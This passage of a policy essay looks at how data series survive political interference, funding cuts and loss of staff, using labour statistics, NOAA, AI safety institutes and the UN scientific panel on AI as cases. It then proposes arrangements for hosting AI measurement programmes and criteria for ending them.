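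The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. had pointed out a weakness in the database: damage can rise because people build more in dangerous places, even if the weather stays the same. NOAA could have addressed this by also publishing damage relative to the amount of property exposed, but it ended the updates instead. In August 2026 NOAA also withdrew support for an annual report on the Arctic environment (Yang, 2026, *Trump administration pulls support for annual Arctic environmental report*).

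### A dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

Governments can also keep a data series going while pressuring the people who produce it. On August 1, 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after a report showed weak job growth (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data*, 2025). The report also revised earlier job figures down, and Trump accused McEntarfer, without evidence, of manipulating the numbers.

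Such revisions are common and have occurred under presidents of both parties (Government Executive, 2025). According to the American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics, August–November 2025* (2025), commissioners play no part in producing the job estimates and see them only shortly before release, so the commissioner could hardly have rigged the revisions.

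US law protected the estimates better than it protected the commissioner. The statute gives commissioners a four-year term "unless sooner removed" (quoted in American Statistical Association, *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025*, 2025). No president had dismissed a commissioner before McEntarfer, according to *Why Trump's firing of the US jobs chief has economists worried*, so custom had provided most of the protection. A year after the dismissal, the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) suggests that this may ease concerns about trust. Choosing a career specialist probably helps, but later commissioners know that they can be fired over an unwelcome number.

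EU law goes further. Since 2015 it has given the heads of national statistical offices sole responsibility for their methods and for the content and timing of releases. It also bars dismissing them for reasons that compromise their professional independence. These rules do not protect them fully. In 2017 a Greek court convicted Andreas Georgiou, a former head of Greece's statistical office, for sending deficit figures to the EU without his board's approval, although the EU's statisticians had accepted the figures.

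Political control can badly distort a statistical series, as it did with Argentina's inflation figures. In 2007 the government replaced officials responsible for the consumer price index. The economist Alberto Cavallo later compared the official index with prices collected from supermarket websites and found that inflation had been nearly three times the official rate. Without a second source of prices, economists would have found it much harder to show the size of the error.

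A shortage of staff or money can damage official figures even if no one interferes with the results. The National Center for Education Statistics, which runs the reading assessment that went wrong in 1986, had only three employees left in March 2025, according to The Living Library's *The Nation’s Data at a Crossroads*. That autumn a federal government shutdown stopped the October household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month. Restoring the funding could not fill the gap, because people can't reliably remember months later whether they were looking for work in a particular week.

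### AI institutes with new names and tasks

Government measurement of AI has had weaker legal foundations than labour statistics. The reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order lasted less than 15 months. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect quarterly reports from developers, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order. The duties therefore produced no regular series that a later government could resume.

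The UK and US institutes survived, but their governments gave them new names and priorities in 2025. In February the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on serious risks such as cyberattacks, crime and chemical or biological weapons. The minister responsible said it would not focus on freedom of speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included serving as industry's main contact in government and opposing foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. Both governments could make these changes without legislative approval because the institutes had not been created by statute.

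A series measuring how much AI systems help with biological weapons fits both the old and the new mandates. A series measuring whether chatbots treat ethnic groups differently fits the new mandates much less well, and could end even if the institute running it stayed open.

Both institutes have relied on voluntary agreements with developers for access to unreleased models. Non-profit evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill, and they need donors. METR refuses payment from the companies it assesses, so its long series of measurements depends on donors who may lose interest or prefer newer projects.

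### The two international assessments

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. It grew out of the UK's 2023 summit on AI safety. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, governments nominated an advisory panel, and the UK provided the secretariat through its AI Safety Institute. The interim report came out quickly, about six months after the summit, but a summit agreement does not oblige any country to keep funding the work.

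The UN panel has a firmer mandate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members serving three-year terms. The panel must produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, and it cannot cover military AI. Its members' terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly will review the panel in the session that starts in September 2027 and may then decide whether and how it continues.

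The resolution provides no new money. It asks the UN to support the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The panel's first report (2026) thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund for money or in-kind help. The UN office that coordinates the secretariat has also relied heavily on voluntary funding, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count*.

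Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel named its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of members' interests. They want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is tied to a particular output. In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Publishing amounts, conditions and interests would let outsiders judge the risk that such ties influence findings, though the ties alone don't show that anyone altered one.

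Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter the panel's conclusions. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the panel's findings need no UN review or approval. The panel's drafting staff report to the panel on content and to a UN university on administration, which provides some of the separation the critics want. The panel still faces some political opposition. A US official quoted by the Inquirer criticised how the UN had chosen the panel's members and rejected ceding authority over AI to international bodies, although the panel has no power to regulate.

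The UN panel produced its preliminary report in about three months and published a brief on AI capacity-building in November 2026. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Having two international assessments offers less protection than it seems to, because Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the safety report, and both review other people's research instead of testing models. The panel cites METR and Epoch AI on the pace of progress, so losing either group's data series would weaken its work.

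### Five kinds of host

| Host | Funding | Access to company data | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Potentially large, but often decided yearly | Strong if a law requires it, otherwise by agreement | Good from companies, weak from ministers without legal protection | Moderate |
| University | Mostly short grants | Public data and whatever companies volunteer | Usually strong, though companies may fund research | Quick to start, but staff move on |
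| Charity | Donations | Depends on goodwill | Good from governments, less certain from donors | Fast |
| Industry body | Members' fees | Potentially the deepest | Weak, since members can block bad news | Fast on shared threats |
| Treaty body | Contributions from states | Only what states agree to require | No single government controls it, but several may block it | Slow |

The UN panel resembles a treaty body but is based on a General Assembly resolution, which states can change more easily than a treaty. An industry body can supply usage figures and warnings about attacks, but it should not be the sole judge of its own members.

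The best pair of hosts for most AI data series would be a government agency and a university or charity in another country. The agency can require data from companies, and its partner can keep publishing if a minister objects. The two hosts should have different main funders, unlike Scripps and NOAA.

### An arrangement built to last

A law should name the properties to measure, such as how much AI systems help people cause serious harm and the rate of incidents, and let the host institutions choose the tests. It should require developers to supply the data and give career staff control over methods and results. It should also limit the grounds for dismissing the head of the programme, but staff control matters more because it still works if a government replaces the head.

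Funding should be committed for five to ten years at a time. An endowment would be safer. At a return of 3.5% a year above inflation, a $10 million endowment would pay for a programme costing $350,000 a year. That is the Scripps carbon dioxide programme's budget after its cuts, excluding the help NOAA provides. An AI programme costing $2 million a year would need an endowment of about $57 million. A levy on developers could raise the money, as long as no developer could reduce its share because it disliked a result.

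Both hosts should run the core tests every year and keep copies of the tasks, raw results and old models. They should compare results on the same open model before each release. They can divide the optional modules between them to save money.

The hosts should publish release dates at least a year ahead and let ministers and companies see results only shortly before everyone else. If a release is late, they should give the reason in writing on the scheduled day. A fixed calendar makes it harder to hold back a bad figure until after an election or a company's share sale.

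Staff should propose changes to the method before they see the results those changes would affect. Both hosts should then run the old and new methods together for at least one wave, or declare a break in the data series if a leak has made the old method unusable. Keeling's decision to keep the old calibration gases is a good model.

A succession plan should name a deputy for every essential role and say when the second host takes over, for example after two missed releases. Once a year, staff at the second host should run a small wave using only the written instructions, which would reveal anything the first team knows but hasn't written down. The contract should give the second host the right to use the series' tasks, data and name. Climate Central could build on a public archive, but a private evaluator might treat its secret tasks as property to sell.

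### When to end a series

Some measurement series should end because they take staff and money from better measurements, and because people may still trust an old number after its meaning has changed.

METR found this when it measured how much AI speeds up software developers by comparing the time they took on tasks with and without AI. Its early-2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, and follow-up data suggested that newer models sped them up. But some developers declined to take part, or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the raw data probably understated the gain. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on one task hard to define. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable and describes a search for alternatives, including automated analysis of records from coding agents. METR was right to stop relying on the old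 method while still trying to measure the same property.

Dull results are a weaker reason to stop measuring. Sundquist and Keeling point out that a British programme began measuring ozone over Antarctica in 1957–58, and its scientists discovered the ozone hole nearly thirty years later. A rule that ended any measurement series after ten uneventful years would have ended this one before the discovery.

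The people deciding should therefore ask what they would learn from a future change in the score. They can learn nothing more about progress from a saturated mathematics test. But if every model refuses nearly all requests in a test that asks for help with a poison, later results can still show that safeguards have become worse. Running that test every two years instead of every quarter would cut the number of rounds in a decade from 40 to five and still catch a lasting decline.

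A series should end if its instrument no longer measures the property and can't be repaired, if another series measures the same thing better, or if no plausible result would change what anyone believes or does. Every five years, a panel of users from outside the host and the measured companies should review whether any of these conditions holds and publish its reasons. Before ending a series, the host should give a year's notice, run a last wave alongside any replacement, and archive everything needed to restart. If the host proposes to stop just after an embarrassing result, the panel should require one more wave before it decides.
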